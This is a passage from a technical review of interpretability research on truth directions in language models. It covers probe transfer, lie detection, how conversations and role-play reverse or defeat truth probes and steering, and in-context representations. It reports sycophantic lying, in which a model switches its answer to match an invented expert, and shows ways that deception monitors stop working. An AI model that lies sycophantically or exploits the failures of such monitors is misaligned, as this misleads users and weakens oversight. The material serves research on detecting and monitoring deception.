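The reversal can last longer in other models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent study of 14 small models, fitted a direction to affirmative statements at a layer halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

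For simple facts, the direction also becomes steadier with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's direction varies across early layers but stays similar across late ones. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, James Henry followed 17 other concepts, including certainty and deception, and found the large rotations described earlier. To check that these were more than estimation error, he split the examples in half and fitted a direction to each half at the layer where the concept was clearest. In seven models the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, compared with 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which a concept forms. Estimates at the start of that range are probably noisier, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated.

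Henry tested whether it helps to wait until a direction stops turning before fitting a probe, and found no advantage beyond that of using a later layer. He removed the concept's direction, either where separation peaked or just past the range of layers in which the direction turns, and measured how much separation survived in the final layer. Removing it past that range worked better in 341 of 493 pairs of concept and model. But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it worked better in only 263 pairs, which is no better than chance. Intervening later helps because it leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. In an earlier version of the paper, Henry drew the opposite conclusion because of a faulty control.

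The best depth for reading truth varies between studies. In Vicidomini's 14 models, truth was most readable between about 35 and 65 percent of the way through the layers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted directions to right and wrong answers in five models and found the best layers at 56 to 70 percent. They call this depth universal, but they tested only nominal depths from 60 to 90 percent, so they could not have found a better layer earlier in the network.

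Vicidomini also read truth from each block's output separately, at the layer where it was clearest. In all 14 models, the attention output separated true from false statements better than the feed-forward output or the whole residual stream did. For Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROCs were 0.887 for attention, 0.814 for feed-forward and 0.787 for the residual stream. This may be because attention gathers the parts of the statement at its last token, where the residual stream already holds much else that varies between statements.

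### Sums and counts

To see how truth directions depend on the task, Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that take different numbers of steps to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fell into two groups:

| Statement | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | Early to middle |
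| Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | Late |
| 37 + 15 = 52, and sums with two or three operations | Late |

The two-city statements don't require counting, because the model can check each city separately. A probe trained on them had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements, so the direction did not carry over. Truth was also harder to read from the five-city statements, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.82. When probes were trained and tested on the same kind of statement, adding a third city lowered the AUROC from about 1.0 to 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

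Poulis and colleagues argue that an inability to count can't explain the poor transfer, since the five-city probe works fairly well. But they did not check the model's own answers, and a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.82 even if the model had only a rough sense of how many cities are German. The harder statements were also longer, which could affect the probes independently of the number of steps.

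At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first three kinds of city statement in the table. The same probe did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three, so difficulty affected transfer more than subject did.

The probe could separate true statements from false ones well even when the truth signal was small. It did so for both simple city statements and one-step sums, although projection onto the truth direction accounted for 17 percent of the variance among the city statements at layer 25 and only 1 percent among the sums.

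### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth rather than the difficulty. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five sets of claims:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
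- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** whether a described action is wrong.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of claim and transferred well to the other four. Negation may explain some of this. Another language model wrote the first four sets and made many of the false claims by adding "not" to true ones, so detecting negation could have helped a probe. Negation is a weaker explanation for transfer to the ethical claims, because they came from an older dataset and had a different format.

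The probes almost entirely failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was *sycophantic* lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the expert favoured a different answer from the model's original one and the model switched to it. The honest comparison used the same biography and question, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5 percent of cases.

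For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then presented true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as lies, because the user expected falsehoods, and called the set "expectation-inverted". With these labels, a probe that tracks literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracks violations of the user's expectations would score near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction seems to have disturbed the usual direction. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. It evidently tracked literal truth to some extent, but with the sign reversed because its training labels counted true statements as lies.

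When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data together, including both kinds of lie and three earlier tests of deception, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

### Why the ordinary angle between probes misleads

If two probes point in different directions, we might expect neither to work on the other's data. But the cosine similarities between the probes that Ying and colleagues trained were near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). Another measure, *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, explained 98 percent. For probes w_A and w_B, it is:

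cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test set. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot.

For example, suppose the test activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first coordinate. The second hardly changes from one text to another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 200 matter for their data. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions can be nearly arbitrary,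 which brings the ordinary cosine closer to zero.

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the close fit to future work, but much of the fit follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test set, and dividing it by the two square roots gives their correlation. Each domain's own probe separates true from false statements in that domain almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must separate them well too. Suppose the two classes are the same size, one probe's scores match the labels exactly, and the other's are normally distributed with the same spread in each class. Correlations of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 then give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.79, which lie close to a straight line.

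We can't use this measure to predict how a probe will do on a kind of statement that nobody has labelled, because computing it requires another probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain. Anyone who has those examples can measure transfer directly, though the measure still explains why a probe transferred.

### Whether tasks share a truth direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, used a language model to mark the answers, and trained probes to predict which were correct. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between probes was usually below 0.5, and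 more similar probes tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

"Orthogonal" is a loose description of these cosines. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a cosine of 0.4 would indicate a strong relationship. If ordinary cosines are unreliable for the reasons above, even a value near zero would not show that two directions are unrelated.

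Armstrong and colleagues give an example, although they draw the opposite conclusion from it. They fitted a direction to each of three benchmarks, using only 50 questions per benchmark: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions, here in biology) and TruthfulQA. In two of their models, the cosines between these directions were all below 0.15 in absolute value. The ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to the directions being nearly perpendicular. Yet the ARC direction transferred to related MMLU subjects, where choosing answers with it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities.

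Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's coordinates as possible, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15 percent of their coordinates. This too is weak evidence that the probes detect different properties. When several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe uses one and leaves out the rest, so two probes for the same property can use different coordinates.

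The transfer failures don't depend on any measure of angle. Azizian and colleagues suggest that they arise because the activations for each task form a separate cluster. The direction from wrong to right answers must also differ between tasks, because a shift between clusters alone would change all of a task's scores by the same amount and leave the AUROC within that task unchanged.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Ying and colleagues' five sets contain statements that the models didn't write, whereas Azizian and colleagues studied the models' own answers. A false statement about Berlin may contradict what the model has stored, but a model's own wrong answer is usually one it treated as plausible. A probe applied to such answers may therefore detect how confident the model was rather than whether it represented the answer as false. Signs of confidence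 could easily differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem.

They also interpret joint training differently. Suppose that truth shifts activations only along the first of three coordinates in domain A, and only along the second in domain B. A probe trained on either domain is then useless on the other. But the sum of the two probes, (1, 1, 0), separates true from false in both domains, even though they share no truth direction. So a probe can work on every domain in its training set without having found a general direction. A better test is to try the probe on a domain left out of training. If truth shifts activations only along the third coordinate in domain C, the summed probe does no better than chance there.

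Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. These probes did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, and so did the best weighted sum of six separate probes, one for each task. A more elaborate classifier, which chose among 16 small networks, did no better. Training on all seven tasks together gave about the same accuracy as adding up the seven separate probes.

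The case for a shared direction is therefore strong for Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth, where a probe trained on one kind works on the others. It is much weaker for sycophantic lies, where the joint probe could be a sum of unrelated parts, as they note.

### Removing directions to see what remains

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions more systematically by removing them one at a time. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every domain, and the next few, all perpendicular to it and to one another, were also accurate. Two perpendicular probes can therefore both detect truth across many subjects. This is another reason not to infer from a low cosine that two probes detect different notions of truth.

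Ying and colleagues then deleted these directions, and others shared by groups of domains, and trained new probes on single domains. Each new probe was accurate on its own domain and close to chance on the rest. They call the directions these probes found domain-specific truth directions, but the directions could also reflect accidental differences between the true and false examples in a dataset.

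A second experiment looked for directions between these extremes. Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to judge one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, and retrained the probes for the other four kinds. The retrained probes still worked on their own kind of truth, which they could not have done if all five kinds depended on a single direction. But they transferred to some domains and not to others, whereas transfer would not have changed if each kind had its own direction. This is the best support for the paper's main claim, that some truth directions serve all domains, some serve a few and some serve only one.

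They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with the directions to see whether the model uses them. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a domain-specific direction raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. Adding the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, because it increased the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor than the correct answer's.

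Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for detecting falsehood but not for controlling a model. The effects are too small to be strong evidence, and they mostly changed the model's confidence rather than which answer it ranked highest. The test also favoured the factual directions because it contained only factual questions, whereas the general direction had to fit sycophantic lies as well. Marks and Tegmark obtained much larger effects, but they measured whether the model judged a statement in its prompt to be true. A vector might change that judgement without changing which facts the model can recall.

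### What the dominant direction misses

Vicidomini asked how much of a model's truth signal lies along one dominant axis. He used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted the activation of one from that of the other. The axis is the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Finding it doesn't require knowing which sentence in each pair is true, except to decide which end means "true". He compared it with a logistic regression probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

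| Statements | Pairs | AUROC of the dominant axis | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

He takes the gap between the columns as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when the model has learned less or when the subjects are mixed. But a linear probe also uses only one direction, and it reaches 0.841 on the mixed statements (last row). The direction of largest difference is therefore a poor approximation of the probe's direction.

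The link between the gap and a model's knowledge is also uncertain. Vicidomini measured the share of 200 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly, and reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as this share rises, but his results include exceptions. The larger Granite model completed more prompts correctly than the smaller one (34 percent against 26) but had a slightly bigger gap. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed slightly fewer correctly than the original, but its gap was 0.007 rather than 0.098.

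One of his controls is useful for anyone who fits a truth direction. He ended every sentence with a full stop and took the activation there. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs between the two sentences ("star" or "planet"), so subtracting their activations mixes the model's representation of truth with the identity of those words. In six models, removing the full stop raised the average AUROC from 0.500 to 0.534 at the embedding layer, before the model had processed anything. It also reduced the average gap between axis and probe from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have made truth seem to lie almost entirely along one axis.

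### How training and prompts move the direction

The distance between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods depends partly on the model's post-training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, fictional, logical and definitional claims, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

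They suggest that this shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes a model's behaviour and its representations at the same time. The probes were also well short of reliable before post-training, with an AUROC of 0.74.

Adding a few words to the prompt can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements, then on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular through much of the network. Different wordings of the request gave directions similar to one another.

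Their control experiments help separate the effect of the question from that of the closing cue, "Answer:". When they kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright", the direction moved, though less than with the real question. So the change in direction depends heavily on the closing cue. This is plausible because the model is about to produce a reply at "Answer:", whereas at a full stop it has only processed the preceding text.

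Asking for a judgement helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, the question raised the one-step arithmetic probe's average AUROC on simple factual statements from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-step probe transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. The meaningless prompt produced no such improvement. In Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting statements instead. It did not make probes transfer to the harder counting tasks in any of the models.

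Rewording the statement itself can reduce probe accuracy more. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained new probes on each altered version. The new probes still lost accuracy, which would not have happened if rewording had only rotated the truth direction, because retraining would have recovered it.

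The AUROC fell as the text became less familiar to the model. Haller and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the decline was steepest on MMLU, with a standardised slope of −1.76, compared with −0.43 to −0.77 on three other datasets. The AUROC of small neural networks fell much as that of linear probes did, so using a more flexible classifier did not prevent the decline. The decline also appeared on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, and larger models were no more robust.

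Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a form tied to familiar wording. But some of their changes could also have made the statements harder to understand, since a typing error in a city's name can hide which city it is and a machine translation may contain mistakes. The model's own true-or-false verdicts also got worse, which supports this second explanation. On simple statements, the verdicts and both probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the verdicts declined faster, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes. The activations therefore still held some information about truth that the model's answers no longer reflected.

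## How representations shift during a conversation

When a question comes at the end of a long conversation, attention can bring in information from the preceding text at each layer, so the activation at the question's last token depends on the conversation as well as on the question. Poulis and colleagues found that a few words of instruction can rotate a truth direction, and a conversation supplies far more text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how a conversation changes representations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

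### The same questions at every turn

A language model wrote yes-or-no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science and the identity of the model being studied, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

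The researchers added each question to a conversation, followed by "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the activation at the answer word to see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90 percent of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was correct, and applied the resulting direction unchanged at later and later points in a conversation.

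They summarised the results with a *margin score*. If φ(q, a) is the regression's score for answer a to question q, before its conversion to a probability, then:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

A question whose correct answer scores 2 and whose wrong answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1.5 and 0.5, their order has reversed and the question adds −2. A change that affects both scores equally cancels out. In one of the conversations below, the scores of both answers drifted downwards, which could cause errors in a monitor with a fixed threshold even if the margin stayed the same. Because the margin is a sum, it can also be positive when most questions have reversed, as with contributions of 5, −1, −1 and −1.

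### Opposite day

The first test was a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model plays along, then answers two questions falsely, saying for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. In an empty prompt, the direction cleanly separated correct from wrong answers. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the two false answers. A direction for ethical judgements also reversed. The shrinkage after the announcement resembles what Ying and colleagues saw when they told a model to pretend to be dishonest and truth probes fell close to chance.

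Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, so the direction may have tracked the answer expected in context. In ordinary prompts the expected answer is also the true one, so the training data could not be used to distinguish them. As with negation, a probe fitted on ordinary prompts would pick up both signals, and its scores would reverse on opposite day if the signal for the expected answer were stronger.

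Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy here, refitting the direction with opposite-day versions of the training questions included, still labelled by the facts. The expected answer now matches the label only half the time, so it no longer helps the regression predict the label. The refitted direction should still work on opposite day, but its training doesn't protect it from contexts that change the activations in other ways.

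### Conversations that reverse their own topic

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both conversations, even with the refitted direction, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. For the consciousness questions, the "correct" answer was that the model has no experiences, which is open to dispute. The chakra conversation was meant to provide less ambiguous cases.

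Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way (percent correct):

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A truth probe would be most useful if it classified the model's false answers as false. Here the probe's output reversed along with the answers, so it gave no more warning of an error than the answers themselves did.

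Who wrote the conversation made little difference. When the researchers put the user's side of the consciousness conversation to Gemma itself, with small changes to fit its replies, the margin reversed in a similar way. The role the model played in the conversation mattered more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn.

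Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved after the model supplied a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious.

The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved well back towards the correct answers but did not become reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly, so the margin does not always match the model's answers.

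Among smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B showed a reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even in an empty prompt, so there was no initial separation to reverse. CCS, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, was more fragile than logistic regression. Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 of 100 CCS runs that classified at least 90 percent of new generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

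The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probes could detect factuality, and it stayed fairly stable in later layers. The paper's main text places this starting point about a third of the way through the model, but its appendix gives layers 24 to 26, which is closer to 40 percent of the way through Gemma's 62 layers. The researchers therefore found no earlier band of layers where the probe classified facts correctly and the conversation had not yet taken effect.

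The effect of steering could also reverse. To test this, the researchers fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty prompt, but towards "No" on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the conversation, so a steering vector that passes a test in one long conversation may fail in another. Because this direction came from a different position, the experiment does not show that the factuality direction itself influences answers.

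### Belief, role or a faulty probe

One explanation is that the model's beliefs change, so that by the end of the conversation it treats the claims about chakras as true. Another is that the activations represent what the model's current role would say. A third is that the probe always measured something other than truth that coincides with it in short prompts.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. The scripted argument is their strongest evidence, because the representation reverses with every change of speaker, which a belief would be unlikely to do. The stories also fit this explanation, because the model narrates their claims without asserting them. The stories count against a simple version of the faulty-probe explanation too, in which the direction detects whether an answer agrees with earlier text. But the comparison rests on two stories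 and a few conversations, which differ in more than their framing.

The two explanations, that the model is playing a role and that the probe is faulty, partly overlap. If the direction represents what the current speaker would assert, it only looked like a truth direction because a default assistant usually asserts true things. It is still unknown whether the activations also hold the facts somewhere else, in a form that doesn't change with the role. Researchers could test this by training a probe on many roles and trying it on one left out. Success would show that the facts remain readable whatever the role. Refitting the probe on opposite day was a small version of this test, and the refitted probe failed on new conversations.

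*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly trains a probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. The probe should recover the model's *default belief*, defined as the answer the model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, checked with five sampled replies. The definition excludes questions the assistant gets wrong, so a probe that passes would recover correct answers that the model consistently gives by default but is now contradicting. Its behavior on questions the model gets wrong would remain untested.

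*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares claims that a role would believe ("era-believed") with claims that even the role would consider false ("era-false"). Suppose a model plays a physician in 1700. "Bloodletting cures fevers" and "The heart is in the foot" are both false, but the physician would say only the first. A truth direction should give both claims low scores, while a direction for the role's opinions should separate them.

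A change of belief should also have consequences outside the role. A model that had come to believe in chakras should rely on them when planning a patient's treatment, even if nobody asks for its opinion, and should keep doing so after the role ends. The added self-criticism is a rough test of this, and it produced only a partial recovery. That could mean that something lasting had changed, or that one exchange is too little to outweigh a long conversation still in the prompt.

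All of these experiments hold a direction fixed and measure how activations move relative to it. The direction that best separates two classes could also change during the conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that each was most similar to those of neighbouring turns, so the direction shifted steadily. However, the study accepted turns with as few as five examples per class, so the fitted directions could contain large errors. Neighbouring turns also share most of their text, which could make their errors similar. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found no consistent change across turns for four persona attributes, though a Llama model slightly exceeded the limit the study had set in advance for overall stability.

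### Maps learned from the prompt

A prompt can also rearrange a model's representations of familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. At a late layer, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions. Once the walk was long enough, the plot resembled the grid.

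They measured the fit with *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words on the map. Suppose four words form a ring and their representations lie at the corners of a unit square. The energy is 4 if neighbours on the ring are at neighbouring corners, but it rises to 6 if two adjacent words swap places, because two of the four links become diagonals. The energy would be zero if all the representations were identical, so the researchers repeated the measurement with standardised activations and got similar but noisier results.

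The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid next words, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the map and then uses it. They also linked the days of the week into a ring in a shuffled order. The circle of days in calendar order stayed in the two main directions, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the new neighbours.

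*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply from 2026, proposes a simpler mechanism with two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads then find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", they predict "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid step on the grid. Setting the 32 strongest induction heads to zero cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and doing the same to previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid structure remained in the representations without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads, so the model can represent the grid and still predict badly.

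Copying from the previous token could also produce the map. In a random walk, a word's predecessor is always one of its neighbours, so copying adds an average of the neighbours' activations to the word's own average activation. In the reply, random vectors formed a grid after one such step. On a ring of ten words, for example, adding the neighbours' average strengthens any pattern that varies slowly around the ring, because neighbours then have similar values. The slowest wave grows by a factor of 1 + cos 36°, or 1.81, while a pattern that alternates from word to word cancels to zero. The slow waves end up with the most variance, so a plot of the two directions of greatest variance shows a circle. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from a similar dominance of slow waves.

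This account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start. Noisier averages early in the text can't be the whole reason, because Park and colleagues averaged over a window of fixed length. Real heads also transform what they copy, whereas the toy model adds it unchanged.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar maps in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own reply, but often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, even though the map was at least as clear. In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it. Even on the small grid, the models got only about 40 percent right. Some exceeded 75 percent when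 the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so trouble learning the rule can't explain all the failures. Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely "inert". Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids.

### Straighter paths from token to token

The turning angles discussed earlier described one token's path through the layers. We can also follow the path from token to token at a single layer. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations of successive tokens, the steps are vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured *straightening*, the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one, in the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B. A straighter path might help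 prediction because the model could estimate the next activation by extending the line.

Paths through ordinary prose straightened most at layers 15 to 25, and much less when the researchers shuffled the tokens. Shuffling the tokens is an important control because simple copying also straightens a path. Unrelated positions give an angle of 120 degrees, but the angle falls to about 100 if each activation also contains half of the previous token's vector. Such copying would straighten paths through shuffled text too, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

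Hosseini and colleagues then used random walks on a grid of 36 words and inserted five-word test walks that had not appeared before. The model's representations of the test walks followed straighter paths late in the context than early on, as its predictions improved. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words, though any two quantities that rise steadily over five points will correlate strongly. The effect persisted when each grid position had four interchangeable words and the test used pairs of words that had never appeared together, so memorising word pairs can't explain it.

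Tasks built from separate examples showed a different pattern. In prompts that paired countries with their capitals, the path through the repeated "A:" became straighter with each example, but the straightness of the path through the answer did not change. With riddles, the answer's path became less straight after eight examples. Straightening therefore seems to accompany text that continues predictably, including a repeated template. It is a poor general sign that a model has learned a task. The study was correlational and covered one family of models.

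### Inferring a hidden rule

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a task in which the correct answers reverse. The model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", chooses left or right, and then sees the outcome. Occasionally, and without warning, the correct side switches for all four words. A model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on all four, whereas a model that infers the switch can correct its answers for the other words after the first mistake. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the next word to appear was significantly above chance. Open models from the Llama and Qwen families met this criterion in 16.2 percent of sessions. Larger models met it more often than smaller ones, but the models met it less often than people did.

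They asked whether the model represented the hidden rule in the same way for every word, using two measures:

- **Cross-condition generalisation:** the accuracy of a probe for the rule when trained on some words and tested on others. Testing a truth direction after a conversation it was not fitted on is a check of the same kind.
- **Parallelism score:** the average cosine similarity between the shifts that the change of rule causes in different words' activations. If the rule shifts "baf" by (1, 0) and "teq" by (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8.

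Cross-condition generalisation was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in the others, and parallelism was 0.50 and 0.41 respectively. The differences were clearest in the higher layers. Probes could identify the word itself almost perfectly in both groups. However, larger models inferred more often and tended to have more regular geometry, so differences between models may explain part of the difference between sessions.

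Two training experiments address this better, because they change the same models. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1 percent and made the rule's representation more parallel. Training only on a geometric objective, which rewards parallel shifts, raised the share to 43.2 percent. This objective had little effect when applied only to the lower layers and worked best in the higher ones.

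Zeng and Wang take this as evidence that the geometry supports inference. However, computing the geometric objective requires labels showing which rule applies, so the training also gave the models information about the task. A control that used the same labels without rewarding parallel shifts would separate the effect of the geometry from the effect of the labels. The preprint still has blank figure references, and its numbers may change.

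## Testing whether the model uses a measured structure

Zeng and Wang's results do not show whether a model uses the geometry they measured, and the same doubt applies to anything a probe can read. A property is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from activations, and *used* if changing it would change the output. For example, Ying and colleagues' general truth direction detected falsehood well, but steering with it barely changed the model's answers.

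Suppose a model represents each film review as an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. The second is +1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. Half the reviews are favourable, and the two coordinates agree in 90 percent of them. The next layer's output is twice the first coordinate, so the second has no effect on it. A probe that reads only the second coordinate still predicts the sign of this output with 90 percent accuracy. But changing the activation from (1, 1) to (1, −1) leaves the output at 2, while changing it to (−1, 1) makes the output −2.

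Even a successful intervention can include parts that the model doesn't use. Here the difference of means between favourable and hostile reviews is (2, 1.6). Adding it to the hostile review (−1, −1) gives (1, 0.6) and moves the output from −2 to 2. The second coordinate has no effect on the output, although it accounts for 39 percent of the added vector's squared length.

### Ablation, patching and steering

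Researchers test for use by changing an activation h during a run and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. Along a direction v of length 1, the three common changes are:

- ablation: h + (m − h·v)v, where m is zero or the average projection over many texts
- patching: h + (h′·v − h·v)v, where h′ is the activation from another text
- steering: h + αv, where the researcher chooses α

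If the projection of h onto v is 1, the average projection is 2 and the other text's projection is 4, ablation moves the activation along v by −1 when it sets the projection to zero, or by +1 when it sets it to the average. Patching moves the activation by +3, and steering can move it any distance.

Ablation removes whatever distinguishes one text from another along v. Setting the projection to zero can itself cause damage if zero is an unusual value, so setting it to its average is often better. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably needed something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may still use the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that the model may also represent the feature elsewhere, or that normally inactive components may take over.

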